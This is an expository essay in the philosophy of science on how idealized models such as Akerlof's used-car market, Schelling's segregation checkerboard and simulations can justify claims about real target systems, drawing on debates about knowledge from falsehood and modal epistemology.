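# How idealized models can justify claims about real systems: shared and close causal factors

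## Models, targets and the claims drawn from them

A scientific model is an object, a set of equations or a computer program that people study to learn about something else. The real system they use the model to make claims about is called the target system, or target. Most models are idealized, meaning that they rest on assumptions their builders know are false of the target. For example, economists work out what traders would do if they knew everything, and physicists work out how a block would slide down a plane without friction. Both offer the results as evidence about real markets and real slopes.

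Philosophers of science have long asked what justifies drawing conclusions about a real system, the target, from an idealized model. One common answer is that the causal factors that produce the result in the model must also operate in the target, and that their values or forms there must be close enough to those in the model for the result to carry over. A causal factor is a feature of a system whose change would change the outcome in question. This answer leaves much open, including how close is close enough and how anyone could tell which factors the two systems share. Some well-known models also seem to succeed despite having very little in common with their targets.

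An engineer can use a physical model to estimate how much resistance a ship will meet, by moving a 1:100 replica through water and measuring the drag. The replica copies the shape of the hull but need not copy its material. The engineer cannot just multiply the reading by a hundred, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out, the relation between the two resistances is complicated and nonlinear, and takes a separate study to work out.

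A mathematical model has no hull to measure. Pierre Verhulst and, independently, Raymond Pearl described the growth of a population with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of organisms, r is the rate at which the population would grow if nothing held it back, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest number the environment can support. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. In *What are General Models About?*, Elliott-Graves recounts how Pearl and his colleague Reed matched the curve to the populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, and to laboratory fruit flies.

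One computational model is a program that fills a grid with squares of two colours and moves any square that has too few neighbours of its own colour. It is the modern form of Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which he first ran by hand.

All three models depart from their targets, both by leaving things out and by including falsehoods. Abstraction leaves things out without asserting anything untrue. For example, a mechanical model of the solar system gives the position of each planet over time and omits nearly everything else about it. Idealization replaces the truth with something false, as when the same model treats the planets as perfect spheres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Norton's distinction between idealization and approximation. On this distinction, an approximation is an inexact description of the target itself, such as the statement that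 a pendulum on the wall has a period of roughly two seconds. An idealization introduces a second, imaginary system that stands in for the target, such as a pendulum with a weightless string and a bob of no size.

When a missing feature matters, it is hard to distinguish a model that omits it from one that misrepresents it. An equation for motion on an ice rink that has no friction term might leave friction out or might set it to zero, and real ice has a little. For conclusions about the rink, this distinction matters less than how much difference the omission makes. That difference can sometimes be calculated. Removing the bracketed term, (1 − N/K), from the logistic equation leaves dN/dt = rN, which describes exponential growth. The simpler equation overstates the logistic growth rate by about 1 per cent when the population is one hundredth of K, and gives double the logistic rate when it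 is half of K. Elliott-Graves notes that the exponential model fits bacteria in a laboratory well, but only for a limited time.

### From the model to the target

Written out in full, the inference from a model to its target runs like this:

1. In the model, causal factors F produce outcome E.
2. F also operates in the target.
3. F's value or form in the target is close enough to its value or form in the model.
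4. Nothing else in the target cancels the effect.
5. So E holds, or would hold, in the target.

Steps 2 and 3 are the two conditions at issue throughout: the factors must be shared, and they must be close.

The list reconstructs what similarity accounts of modelling require, and its parts come from different sources. On these accounts, a model predicts or explains because it is sufficiently similar to its target in the relevant respects. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, names Nancy Cartwright, Ronald Giere and Peter Godfrey-Smith among the proponents. The economist Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, found three implicit claims in the theoretical papers he admired: that some regularity occurs in the world, that certain factors operate there, and that the factors cause the regularity. The formal model supports only the claim about causation. Hoyningen-Huene, in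 *Sugden on Economic Models*, quotes Sugden as basing the inference from model to world on "some significant similarity" between the two, which doesn't specify how much similarity is needed.

Khosrowi tries to define "shared" while criticizing a score that counts the features a model and its target have in common. If "shared" meant identical, a parameter that was slightly off because of measurement error would not count, and many useful models would be hardly similar to anything. On a looser reading, a quantity is shared when its value in the model is within some threshold of its value in the target. Step 3 uses this reading and extends it to factors that have a form but no number. The closest source for step 4 is Elliott-Graves, who requires that other causes in the target do not overshadow the one in the model.

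One of Sugden's own examples shows how the steps can be separated. In George Akerlof's model of the market for used cars, each seller knows the quality of his car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. A car is worth its quality to a seller and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to a seller and 3p/4 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay p and no cars are sold.

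That settles step 1. Step 2 is in doubt because, as Sugden observes, Akerlof offered no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. Step 4 is also in doubt, since guarantees and brand names, which Akerlof himself discussed, exist partly to counteract such ignorance. People do buy used cars. Sugden reads the model as displaying in extreme form a tendency that has a milder effect in the real market, where worse cars are offered and prices are therefore lower. On that reading, the outcome in the model differs from the outcome in the claim, so we can't say whether the model supports "the result" without specifying which result is meant.

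### Fixing the claim

So the first task is to fix the claim. People draw at least four kinds from models:

- E is possible: factors like F can bring it about.
- F pushes E in a certain direction.
- E has a certain size.
- F explains E in an actual case.

A claim of possibility requires the least of the target. The causal factor F need only be able to operate in a system of the relevant kind, in roughly the form it has in the model, even if it operates in no existing system. If F could not operate in such a system, the possibility would hold only in the model.

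A claim about the direction of F's effect requires that F operate in the target. F's value there may be far from its value in the model, provided that the effect does not change sign between the two values. The claim can be true even if other causes hide the effect altogether, because F still pushes the outcome in the claimed direction when stronger causes oppose it. Akerlof's model is best read as supporting a claim of this sort about markets in which sellers do know more than buyers.

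A claim about the size of E has much stricter requirements. The difference between F in the model and F in the target must change E by less than the tolerable error, and the fourth step must now account for everything that adds to E or subtracts from it. The ship replica meets the sharing condition about as well as any model could, since a hull of the same shape moves through water, but the naive claim about size still fails.

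Explaining an outcome is a different task from estimating its size. A biologist may be right that crowding halted a population's growth while having only a rough idea of K, and the logistic curve may closely fit a population that stopped growing for another reason. F explains E only if E occurred, F was at work in that case and was strong enough to produce E, and no rival cause produced E instead. The condition about rivals is additional, since the fourth step guards only against causes that cancel the effect. Among the philosophical accounts that Rice surveys, one accordingly requires the parts of the model to correspond to the actual causal mechanism in the target, and another requires model and reality to overlap in the factors that made the difference.

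### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked what residential patterns would arise if members of two groups moved because of their neighbours' colour, without any organization. He set aside organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and acknowledged that both might be more important than his own subject.

He scatters counters of two kinds over a board and leaves a quarter or more of the squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight surrounding squares, or fewer at the edge. A counter is "content" if at least a set share of its neighbours are of its own kind. Each discontented counter moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if the move makes others discontented, and the game ends when all are content.

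Here is a board small enough to follow, with the demand set at one half:

```
Start        After move 1    After move 4

O O . X      O O . .         . . O O
X . . O      X X . O         X X O O
X X O .      X X O .         X X . .
```

At the start seven of the eight counters are content. The exception is the X in the top right corner, whose only neighbour is an O. Counting steps across and down, the nearest empty square that suits it lies three steps away, in the second row and second column, where three of its six neighbours are X. That one move leaves three O counters discontented that were content before: each now has one like neighbour out of three. They move in turn from the top left, taking the higher square where two are equally near. The O in the corner goes two squares to the right, the O that stood beside it goes to the top right corner, and the O in the bottom row moves up one.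 Now all are content. Five of the nine pairs of touching counters matched at the start, and twelve of fifteen match at the end. (This starting position makes for a short game. A random one on so few squares can easily leave a counter with nowhere to go.)

Schelling did the same by hand with 138 counters on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. In the random starting position, on average about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind, and 43 counters were discontented. After moves in one order, that average was four-fifths or five-sixths, and the share of counters with no neighbours of the other kind had risen from about 10 per cent to about 40. With another order, that share reached two-thirds. Some evenly mixed patterns, such as alternating diagonal lines, would leave no counter discontented, but the moves do not lead to them.

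The degree of segregation depends heavily on the strength of the demand. With a demand of about one third, Schelling found only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with more than four when the demand was one half. Others report stronger segregation from weak demands. Sugden describes Schelling's later version, which uses coins on an 8 × 8 grid and takes a one-third demand as its example, and his own runs confirm a strong tendency to sharp segregation even when the demand is quite weak. Elliott-Graves reproduces a run on a 51 × 51 grid in which a demand of 30 per cent is enough to produce marked segregation. The versions differ in their boards and perhaps in the details of movement, which may explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy does not weaken the claim that segregation can arise this way, but anyone using the model to predict how segregated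 a real city should be would have to resolve it first. Schelling similarly thought that his numbers were unlikely to have any counterpart in the living world, but that comparisons among them, such as the effect of making a minority smaller, might extend to it.

The possibility claim is that sharp segregation can arise among people none of whom seeks it. Accepting this claim about cities requires only the modest assumption that people could have the preferences in the model and could move house because of them. Philosophers call the result a how-possibly explanation. On Elliott-Graves's account, it adds a mechanism to the list that investigators should check and gives a reason to expect that segregation might persist in a city after the policies that created it have gone.

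Saying that the mechanism produced the segregation of a particular city is a different claim. The philosopher Michael Weisberg compared a map of Philadelphia from the 2010 census with the output of a Schelling model; in both, 75 per cent of neighbours were of the same race. Elliott-Graves grants that Weisberg did not explicitly offer the mechanism as the actual explanation, but replies that the match cannot show what caused the pattern. Rival causes are well documented, including redlining, the denial of mortgages to residents of black districts. She quotes Richard Rothstein, who holds that explicit public policy segregated every metropolitan area in the United States.

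Schelling's own runs give another reason for doubt. In one, each counter needed three neighbours of its own kind in the eight surrounding squares, however many of the other kind were there. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours were alike in the resulting pattern, and 38 per cent of counters had no unlike neighbour. This was about as segregated as the pattern he got when counters needed at least half their neighbours to be of their own kind. Two different motives led to nearly the same pattern on the same board. If we cannot infer the motive from the pattern even there, we can hardly do so in a city where laws and incomes also sort people.

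For Philadelphia, one would therefore need evidence that residents had mild preferences of this kind and moved because of them (step 2), that the preferences were strong enough, given how much the model's results change between a third and a half (step 3), and that other causes were not responsible instead. Elliott-Graves leaves open that such evidence might turn up and that the mechanism played some part. *The Schelling Model* (2012) is blunter and denies that the model has any connection with the origins of racial segregation in America. That is also a claim about actual cases, so it needs historical evidence too.

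### Models as counterexamples

Showing that something is possible is enough to refute the claim that it cannot happen. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a pair of essays by the philosophers Rubin and Šešelja, discusses how useful this is for policy. Hannah Rubin argues that people base policies on general claims that seem too plausible to question, and that a simple model can provide a counterexample.

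Three models challenge common beliefs about research. In a model by Holman and Bruner, a field tilts towards industry although no scientist has changed a method for money. Industry funds researchers whose legitimate methods happen to favour it, and because they produce more and train more students, their methods spread. Many people assume instead that industry money corrupts science by corrupting scientists, which is why institutions require conflict-of-interest statements. In a model by Zollman, a group is less likely to settle on a falsehood when scientists share less, because a run of misleading evidence does not reach everybody. This goes against the belief that more communication makes for better inquiry. In a model by Fazelpour and Steel, demographic diversity helps a research group even without bringing different ways of thinking, which some consider necessary for the benefit. It helps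 because distrust between groups slows the spread of errors and people conform less in mixed company.

Each of these stories makes sense in plain words, but Rubin argues that someone who holds the general claim will ask exactly how the exception is supposed to come about, and that spelling out the mechanism clearly enough more or less amounts to building a model. Models also allow control that experiments on people do not. Fazelpour and Steel can be certain, as no one could be with real groups, that their simulated groups contain no differences in thinking.

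Rubin writes that such models show that the general claims are false. That seems too quick if the claims are about the actual world. More communication could improve inquiry in every existing research community even if it fails to do so in Zollman's model. The model refutes the belief that more communication must help, along with any policy argument that depends on that belief. Rubin partly concedes this, writing that policymakers may be justified in acting as though the general claim were true if the exception arises only among agents who behave quite unlike real people. Her test is face validation, which a model passes when its agents appear to act as we think real people do.

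Dunja Šešelja draws a weaker conclusion when a model passes that test. She treats the model as a source of hypotheses worth pursuing, but thinks its link to the target remains in doubt until someone compares it with data. Robustness analysis, which varies a model's assumptions to see whether its result survives, does not remove the doubt. Schelling's result is highly robust, yet she judges the model unfit to guide policy wherever segregation has other causes. Zollman published his model in 2007, and Derex and Boyd's experimental findings, which Rubin cites in its favour, appeared in 2016. In the nine years between, a research funder would have had good reason to doubt that more communication always helps, but less reason to restrict it.

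## What a person must know before a model can justify a claim

A model can satisfy both conditions without its user knowing it. A man might pick a weather site for its colours, and the site happens to use a forecasting system that almost always predicts the next day's temperature in his city to within two degrees. He believes its forecast of 22 °C for tomorrow, which turns out to be right, but he would have believed a worthless site with the same colours just as readily.

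Whether the forecast justified his belief depends on what the conditions require of him. It may be enough that the causal factors are shared and close. He may also need good reason to believe that they are, or even need to know it.

On an externalist view, the conditions need only hold, because facts that the believer is unaware of can justify a belief. *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (Parker 2020) describes an account of evidence that fits this view. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it is a good indication of it, meaning that the fact is likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely if it is false. Symptoms are then evidence of a disease even if nobody discovers the disease, and the forecast is evidence of tomorrow's temperature no matter who reads it or why. This view is attractive because a forecast's usefulness depends on how the forecasting system relates to the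 weather, which doesn't change with the reader. A stricter standard would also rule out much of what people learn from instruments, since few people who use a thermometer could explain why it works.

A condition can't help anyone choose between models if nobody knows whether the models meet it. If two economists disagree because their models give different results, each can say that his own model has the right factors, and the externalist can only reply that one of them may be correct.

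Internalists therefore want the justification to rest on something the person has. Parker's other account of evidence, a standard Bayesian one, is closer to this. A fact is evidence for a person if, given what she already knows, learning it warrants her in raising the probability she gives to the hypothesis. In Parker's example, a layperson, Jane, learns from a comparison site that a forecasting system very reliably predicts the next day's temperature in her city. The system's forecast of 22 °C is then evidence for Jane, but not, in this sense, for a man who knows only that he likes the colours.

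A modeller may, however, have excellent grounds for thinking that a factor operates in the target and still be wrong. Nobody should blame her for drawing a conclusion from her model, but the model was no guide to the target.

A true belief can be lucky even when it is held for good reasons. *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness* (Bernecker 2022) retells a well-known case in which Henry looks at a barn and believes that it is one, unaware that the area is full of painted façades and that he is looking at the only real barn. Most philosophers deny that Henry knows. Something similar could happen to Jane if a fault made her comparison site show the record of one good system beside the names of ten, and she happened to choose the good one. Her belief that the system is reliable would be true and reasonable, but it would be odd to say that she knew it, or that she knew tomorrow's temperature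 because of it. Cases like this are the best argument for requiring knowledge of the conditions. The drawback is that modellers seldom have such knowledge, and an incomplete case for the conditions would then provide no justification.

These standards suit different questions, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. Whether a model is a guide to its target depends on whether the conditions hold. Whether someone is justified in basing a claim on the model depends on her reasons for thinking they hold, and whether she knows the claim also depends on luck. When someone offers a model to other people as evidence, it is reasonable to require both that the conditions hold and that she has good reason to think so. Parker assumes both in her main example, in which a meteorologist called Sam has good reason to think his forecasting system is highly reliable, and it is.

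### Knowledge from false premises

Idealized models raise a further difficulty because reasoning from them seems to rely on false statements. Philosophers have generally held that we can know a conclusion by inference only if we know the premises, and nobody can know a falsehood. Ball and Blome-Tillmann (2014), in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, defend a version of this principle, which they call counter closure. If the principle is right and a model's assumptions are premises, it is hard to see how anyone learns about a real slope from a frictionless one.

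Ted Warfield challenged the principle in 2005 with a counterexample. He counts the people at his talk, gets 53, and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. In fact there are 52, because he double-counted someone who changed seats. Surely he still knows that he has enough handouts, so a false premise seems to have given him knowledge. Peter Klein offered similar cases of useful falsehoods. In one, a man infers that he has an appointment on Monday from his belief that his secretary told him so on Friday, when in fact she told him on Thursday. In another, a child whose parents say that Santa Claus will leave presents under the tree infers that there will be presents on Christmas morning.

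The usual reply is that the conclusion rests on a nearby truth. Ball and Blome-Tillmann hold that Warfield also believes, perhaps without noticing, that there are approximately 53 people in the room, and that he bases his conclusion on this. They argue that if somebody who had counted fifteen times told him the number was certainly not 53, he wouldn't start to worry about his handouts. His conclusion therefore didn't depend on the exact figure, and he has knowledge despite a falsehood rather than from one.

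They contrast this with the case of Bill, who wants to know whether he needs a winter coat for Toronto in March. He reads that the average low is −5 °C, misremembers the formula for converting it to Fahrenheit, and then makes typing errors that happen to offset the mistake. His calculator shows 18 °F (the right figure is 23, though the paper gives 15), and he correctly decides to take the coat. If he had typed what he meant to, he would have got 49 °F and left the coat at home. Bill's false number does produce his conclusion, and Ball and Blome-Tillmann deny that he knows he needs the coat. The user of a simulation in which a programming error cancels a bad equation would be in the same position.

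In *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, Montminy (2014) examines what a person must have reason to believe for a nearby truth to support their conclusion. In another of Warfield's cases, Ted's watch reads 2:58 when the time is 2:56, and he concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. Montminy supposes that Ted has just woken from a nap indoors, so he has only the watch to go on, and that a reliable source has told him a radio signal keeps it exactly right. If Ted also has reason to think that the watch would be only slightly off if it weren't exact, he knows that he isn't late. If he has no idea what happens when the signal fails, learning that it isn't exactly 2:58 would destroy his reason for believing that it is anywhere near three o'clock. Montminy argues that in this case Ted doesn't know that he isn't late, even though the watch is only two minutes fast.

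Klein suggested that Ted could know by reasoning from a false premise as long as sound reasoning that he hadn't used was available to him. Montminy replies that the alternative reasoning is no better unless Ted has a justified belief about the size of the error. This is a strong argument for the internalist reading of the closeness condition. An error of two minutes is easily small enough for a meeting four hours away, but that doesn't help Ted if he has no reason to rule out an error of five hours.

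Bernecker grants for the sake of argument that falsehoods can yield knowledge, and asks what separates Warfield's case from cases where they plainly don't. In one of those, Smith has good evidence that his colleague Nogot owns a Ford and infers that someone in the office owns one. Nogot owns no Ford, but another colleague does. The obvious suggestion is that 53 is close to the truth while the belief about Nogot is far from it. Bernecker tries several ways of making this precise and finds counterexamples to each:

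- Closeness might mean that the falsehood could easily have been true. But suppose a relative has left Nogot a Ford and the paperwork is a few hours late. The belief is now very nearly true, and Smith is still merely lucky. Conversely, if the talk is so dull that even 52 listeners are a miracle, a 53rd was never likely, and Warfield still knows that he has enough handouts.
- Closeness might be distance in number. But suppose Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, has heard that Jones will get a job, and infers that whoever gets it has nine, ten or eleven coins. Smith himself gets the job and has nine. He is out by one coin and knows nothing of the kind.
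- Peter Baumann proposed that what matters is a rougher method that would have led to the same conclusion. Warfield could have estimated at most 15 people here, 20 there and 30 over there, which is still well under 100. But Smith also had a rougher method, since he could have looked at the Fords in the company car park and considered Ford's share of the market, and that doesn't turn his lucky belief into knowledge.

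These cases are weaker objections to the closeness condition for models than they may seem. Bernecker criticizes measures of how far a false premise is from the truth, whereas the condition for models concerns how much a causal factor differs between two systems, judged by the difference's effect on the outcome. An error of one person, for example, is harmless because the claim is about 100 handouts. The coin case fails because the coins that make the conclusion true are in a different man's pocket. A model fails in the same way if its result holds in the target through an unrelated cause, because it then violates the sharing condition however close its numbers are.

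Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, remove the false premise. On their account, the person in the handout case reasons from two things he knows: that his count came to 53, and that counts like this one are off by about five at most. It follows that there are fewer than 100 people. Whether his count justifies a claim depends on both the claim and the possible error. With 55 handouts instead of 100, he would still have enough for his 52 listeners, but he wouldn't know it, because given a count of 53 there could be 58 people.

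In a note, Hofmann and Kohl extend this to models. A competent user takes a model to place a quantity within some interval, and uses background knowledge to say how wide that interval is. Classical mechanics is accurate in this sense when used for things that move much more slowly than light. They admit that the idea needs more work.

Modellers, unlike Warfield, know that their premises are false. Bernecker mentions that idealizations could be examples of knowledge from falsehood only if they were outright false and scientists didn't realize it. He adds that Roy Sorensen has questioned both assumptions. A physicist who knows that a slope has friction can't infer anything from the belief that it has none, because she has no such belief. She can reason that a block would reach the bottom in two seconds without friction, that friction on this slope would add at most a tenth of a second, and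 that the block will therefore arrive within three seconds. She can know that both premises are true.

So we can learn from a model that is literally false. But the second premise is about the real slope, and the frictionless model can't establish it. Anyone who has counted the people in a room has a fair sense of how wrong such counts can be, but hardly anyone has a similar sense of how wrong it is to assume that traders know everything, so the modeller has to find out.

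### Simulations as arguments and as evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, philosophers spent most of a quarter century arguing over whether simulation is closer to theoretical modelling or to experiment. In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) sides with theory, holding that a simulation is an argument. He claims that one can reconstruct any simulation as an argument that justifies exactly as much as the simulation does, and that running the simulation amounts to going through the argument.

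His example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling while someone keeps pushing it. If we treat it as a pendulum, it obeys

φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ − (γ/m) φ′ + (f₀/ml) cos(ωt)

φ is the angle from the vertical, and φ′ and φ″ are its speed and acceleration. The gum hangs at length l and has mass m, g is the strength of gravity, γ sets the friction, and f₀ and ω are the strength and frequency of the pushes. For some values nobody can solve the equation on paper, so a computer advances in small steps of time. At each step it multiplies the old speed by the length of the step and adds the result to the angle, then updates the speed in the same way using the old acceleration. In Beisbart's reconstruction, the starting angle and speed are two premises, and the rules for updating them are two more. The conclusion lists the angle and speed at every later step.

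Calculating two steps by hand shows how an error can enter. We leave out the friction and the pushes, set g/l to 10 per second squared, release the gum from rest at 0.1 radians, and use steps of a tenth of a second. After one step, the angle is still 0.1 radians and the angular velocity is about −0.1 radians per second. After two steps, the angle is 0.09 radians. The equation itself gives about 0.081, so a machine that followed the rules perfectly would be off by more than 10%. Shorter steps would reduce this error, but not the error from ignoring that real gum stretches.

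Because computers also round off, Beisbart weakens the conclusion to a claim about approximate values. He treats the inference from the step-by-step rules back to the original equation as something the scientist adds. The run itself establishes only that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. To learn about the target, the scientist must still show that the premises are true of it. Beisbart equates this with what scientists call validation and mostly leaves it aside.

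When a simulation is idealized, the premises of its argument are not true. Cosmologists, for example, trace how matter spreads through the universe by following artificial particles that nobody believes exist. Beisbart proposes that the argument in such a case refers to a model system distinct from the target. The argument can then be good, but its conclusion is also about the model system. Everything from step 2 of the inference onwards still needs its own argument.

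Parker agrees that a simulation can't contain information beyond what is implicit in its assumptions, but she denies that its users can learn only what their own knowledge already implied. In her view, a simulation result is usually higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. For example, when a pathologist tells a patient that his tumour is benign, the patient gains evidence that the slides support that diagnosis, even though he hasn't seen them and couldn't read them.

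Sam, the meteorologist, is in much the same position. His forecasting system predicts 41 °C in two days. He hasn't seen the recent observations the forecast uses, and he lacks much of the specialist knowledge behind the system's equations, but he has checked its record for summer highs in his city. The forecast shows him what other people's observations indicate about the coming heat. If he comes to know that it will be about 41 °C, he has learned something his own knowledge did not already imply.

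Parker's other example is an astrophysicist, Sarah, who asks why a certain orbital parameter tends to be near zero for icy bodies beyond Neptune. She suspects an undiscovered planet, writes down Newtonian equations that she has good reason to trust, and runs simulations with a hypothetical planet added, many of which give values near zero. She now has evidence that such a planet would produce the pattern, and some evidence that the planet exists, since its existence would explain a surprising fact. But the equations she already accepted entail the claim about what the planet would do, so if she comes to know that claim, the knowledge is new only in that she hadn't worked it out before.

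The two accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Beisbart explains what connects a simulation's assumptions to its result, and Parker explains how someone who couldn't have supplied the assumptions can still rely on the result. But Sam can rely on a simulation this way only if it has a record of success at the same task. Parker says that scientists often lack the data to test a simulation where they want to use it, and that gaining knowledge from one may therefore be fairly rare. She sets aside models like Schelling's checkerboard, which have no particular target and so no such record. Someone who wants to learn from those models has to rely on their resemblance to real systems.

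### Models as counterparts made to order

*Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (Wirling 2022) develops such an account for claims of possibility. It starts from Sònia Roca-Royes's theory of how we know what is possible for a particular thing. Suppose you want to know whether Joey, a young horse, could jump a 1.3-metre fence with a rider. He has never done it, but Clover and Milton, two horses of the same breed and size, have. You conclude that horses of that breed and size can jump 1.3 metres, and so that Joey can. The inference rests on experience of what actual horses have done and the trivial point that whatever happens is possible.

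Roca-Royes calls Clover an epistemic counterpart of Joey. One thing is an epistemic counterpart of another, with respect to some possibility, if the two are relevantly similar and the first has realized that possibility. We learn from Clover's jump that Joey could jump the same height, but her jump isn't what makes this true. Which similarities are relevant depends on the question. Clover has also given birth to a foal, but she is a mare and Joey is a stallion, so this is no reason to think that he could give birth.

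The theory can't justify a claim that something is possible when we have no experience of a similar case. The record jump that Wirling cites is 2.47 metres, so nobody can point to a horse that has cleared 2.55, and on this theory we should suspend judgement about whether Joey could. Scientists are often in this position, for example when they ask whether a new virus could spread through a population in a way that no similar virus ever has.

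Wirling proposes that scientists who lack a counterpart can build one. They construct a model that resembles the target in the relevant respects and see whether the possibility occurs in it. If it does, they know by experience what happened in the model, and they infer that the same is possible for the target. Models have an advantage over horses because scientists can adjust a model to make it more like the target.

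A computer program contains no salt water, so a model can't always be similar to its target by having the same properties. Wirling borrows a solution from Michael Weisberg, who compares a mathematical model with a mathematical description of the target. She also follows Khosrowi in allowing different kinds of similarity for different kinds of features. Saying that the possibility comes about in the model then means that something relevantly similar to the event in question happens there.

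To infer from a model that something is possible in a real system, a person must know what happened in the model and which features bear on that possibility. For a scale model of San Francisco Bay and a question about disturbance to the ecosystem, the relevant features include the initial salt levels and the flow of tides and rivers, but not surface tension. She must also know enough about the real system to judge whether it has similar features, but she doesn't need a confirmed theory of it. On Wirling's account, someone can learn what is possible for real predators and prey from a standard model of how their numbers rise and fall, without a justified theory of how the animals interact. Wirling admits that it can be hard to tell which features are relevant, especially when data and theory are scarce. The more a person has to know about the real system beforehand, the less the model seems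 to add, a problem that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle.

One could object that studying a mathematical model is only a disciplined way of imagining things. Roca-Royes's theory appeals to people who distrust imagination as a guide to what is possible. As Peter van Inwagen has complained, we can easily picture a purple cow without any idea of how a cow could come to be purple.

Wirling replies that modelling differs importantly from imagining. A modeller has to state her assumptions, because a program won't run if its details are vague. Two people who imagine the same scenario may fill it in differently, whereas two people who run the same model can inspect how it produced its result. Modellers can also use a model to track interactions among very many parts, which nobody can do in their head. Once a modeller has fixed the model's structure, she doesn't decide what happens in it.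 Wirling concedes that some models may be no better than thought experiments, and those can't serve as counterparts.

The reply explains how we can know about the model, but it doesn't show that the model is a counterpart. I could write a program in which a horse clears 2.55 metres, state every assumption and let anyone inspect the result. But if the horse in the program has muscles that no real horse could have, we learn nothing about Joey. Wirling lists three open questions: which similarities justify a claim of possibility, how they differ from those needed for a claim about what is actual, and how we recognize them.

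### When the conditions are only probable

Most people who use a model neither know that the conditions hold nor lack all reason to think so. Suppose that in an engineer's model of a bay, a new barrier makes the water saltier where a city draws its supply. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the model's causal factors also operating in the bay. If they do, she gives 0.8 to their being close enough. If both conditions hold, she gives 0.95 to the water's becoming saltier, which leaves a little room for other causes to cancel the effect. If either condition fails, she gives it 0.2, since it might happen for some other reason. Then:

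```
Both conditions hold:    0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
The water gets saltier:  0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.74
```

If the model were flawless and nothing in the bay could cancel the effect, the 0.95 would become 1, but the answer would rise only to 0.776. A finer grid, a thousand more runs or a mathematical proof of what happens in the model couldn't raise it further while her doubts about the conditions remained. She would gain more by learning about the bay. If measurements there raised the probability of closeness from 0.8 to 0.9, the answer would be about 0.81, even with the original 0.95.

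More generally, if L is the probability that both conditions hold and b is the probability of the result if they don't, the probability of the result is at most L + (1 − L)b. This probability can be high even when the model adds little to it. If b is 0.9, the engineer would end up at about 0.94, but she has learned very little from the model if she would have said 0.9 without it.

The example also suggests that a model can give a claim some support even when the person using it doesn't know that the conditions hold. The engineer knows neither condition, and few people would say that she knows what the barrier will do. But if she would have said 0.2 without the model, it has raised her estimate considerably, perhaps enough to justify changing the plans. Parker says much the same of Sam, who might rightly advise the city to issue a heat warning based on a forecast that doesn't give him knowledge.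 The engineer does need a reason for the 0.9 and the 0.8, because if she made them up, the 0.74 is unjustified.

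## Showing that the model and the target share causal factors

The engineer put the probability that her model's causal factors also operate in the bay at 0.9. To justify that number, she has to work out which factors produce the result in her model and find evidence that each of them operates in the bay. She then has to list what her model leaves out about the bay and ask whether any of it would block or reverse the effect.

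Two models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe show what this involves. The forests' thick canopy had thin patches where trees of many ages and species could grow. A forest takes centuries to renew itself, too long for anyone to watch, so ecologists used models to look for the cause of the patches. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes one that Wissel published in 1992. Each cell of a grid passes from open ground to birch, then to mixed forest and mature beech, and becomes open again when the old beech falls. With this rule alone, a random starting pattern never becomes patchy. Wissel added a rule that when an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north, which has lost its shade, may die too. Patches then form from a random start.

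Comparing the two versions of the model shows that loss of shade produces the patches in it. Akerlof identified his factor in the same way, by showing that trade takes place in his market when neither buyers nor sellers know the quality of a particular car. The evidence that loss of shade matters in real forests came from beeches, which cannot tolerate strong sun on their trunks.

Storms are one feature of real forests that Wissel's model leaves out. A later model, BEFORE, includes tall trees and winds that topple them, and its forest still forms a mosaic. An extreme storm makes the damaged area uniform, but this effect disappears after about a hundred years. Storms therefore don't overturn Wissel's result, although they do make neighbouring patches develop in step, an effect that a model without storms can't show. This conclusion also comes from a model, which needs the same checks.

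Even if a model passes all these tests, it is not obvious why an event on a grid gives us reason to expect anything to happen in a forest. Sugden, Uskali Mäki and Nancy Cartwright have given different answers.

### Credible worlds

Sugden argues that we reason from a model to its target by induction, much as we reason from one real place to another. Someone who has found segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and several other industrial cities will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces, whatever they are, probably operate there. Sugden thinks an imaginary city can support this kind of inference just as Baltimore does. He doubts that Cleveland's layout resembles Baltimore's any more than it resembles a checkerboard.

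The imaginary city has to be credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about how the world works. Sugden compares it to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but must act in character. He offers two main tests. A model's assumptions must be consistent with each other, so people shouldn't calculate expertly in one part of it and act from habit in another. They must also fit what we know about real causes. Akerlof's assumption that prices settle where supply meets demand passes this second test because economists have seen it happen in many real and laboratory markets. His assumption that a car is worth exactly 50% more to a buyer than to a seller is harmless, though more specific than the model needs. A novelist does the same when she makes her hero 48 and has him live in Ipswich, though the plot needs only a middle-aged Englishman.

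Sugden sets out three forms of the inference. Two of them, for explaining a regularity and for predicting it, assume that the factor operates in the real world, so they can't help a modeller establish that it does. In the third, the factor causes a regularity in the model and the same regularity occurs in the real world, so there is reason to believe that the factor operates there too. This support is weak if the regularity often has other causes, as segregation does.

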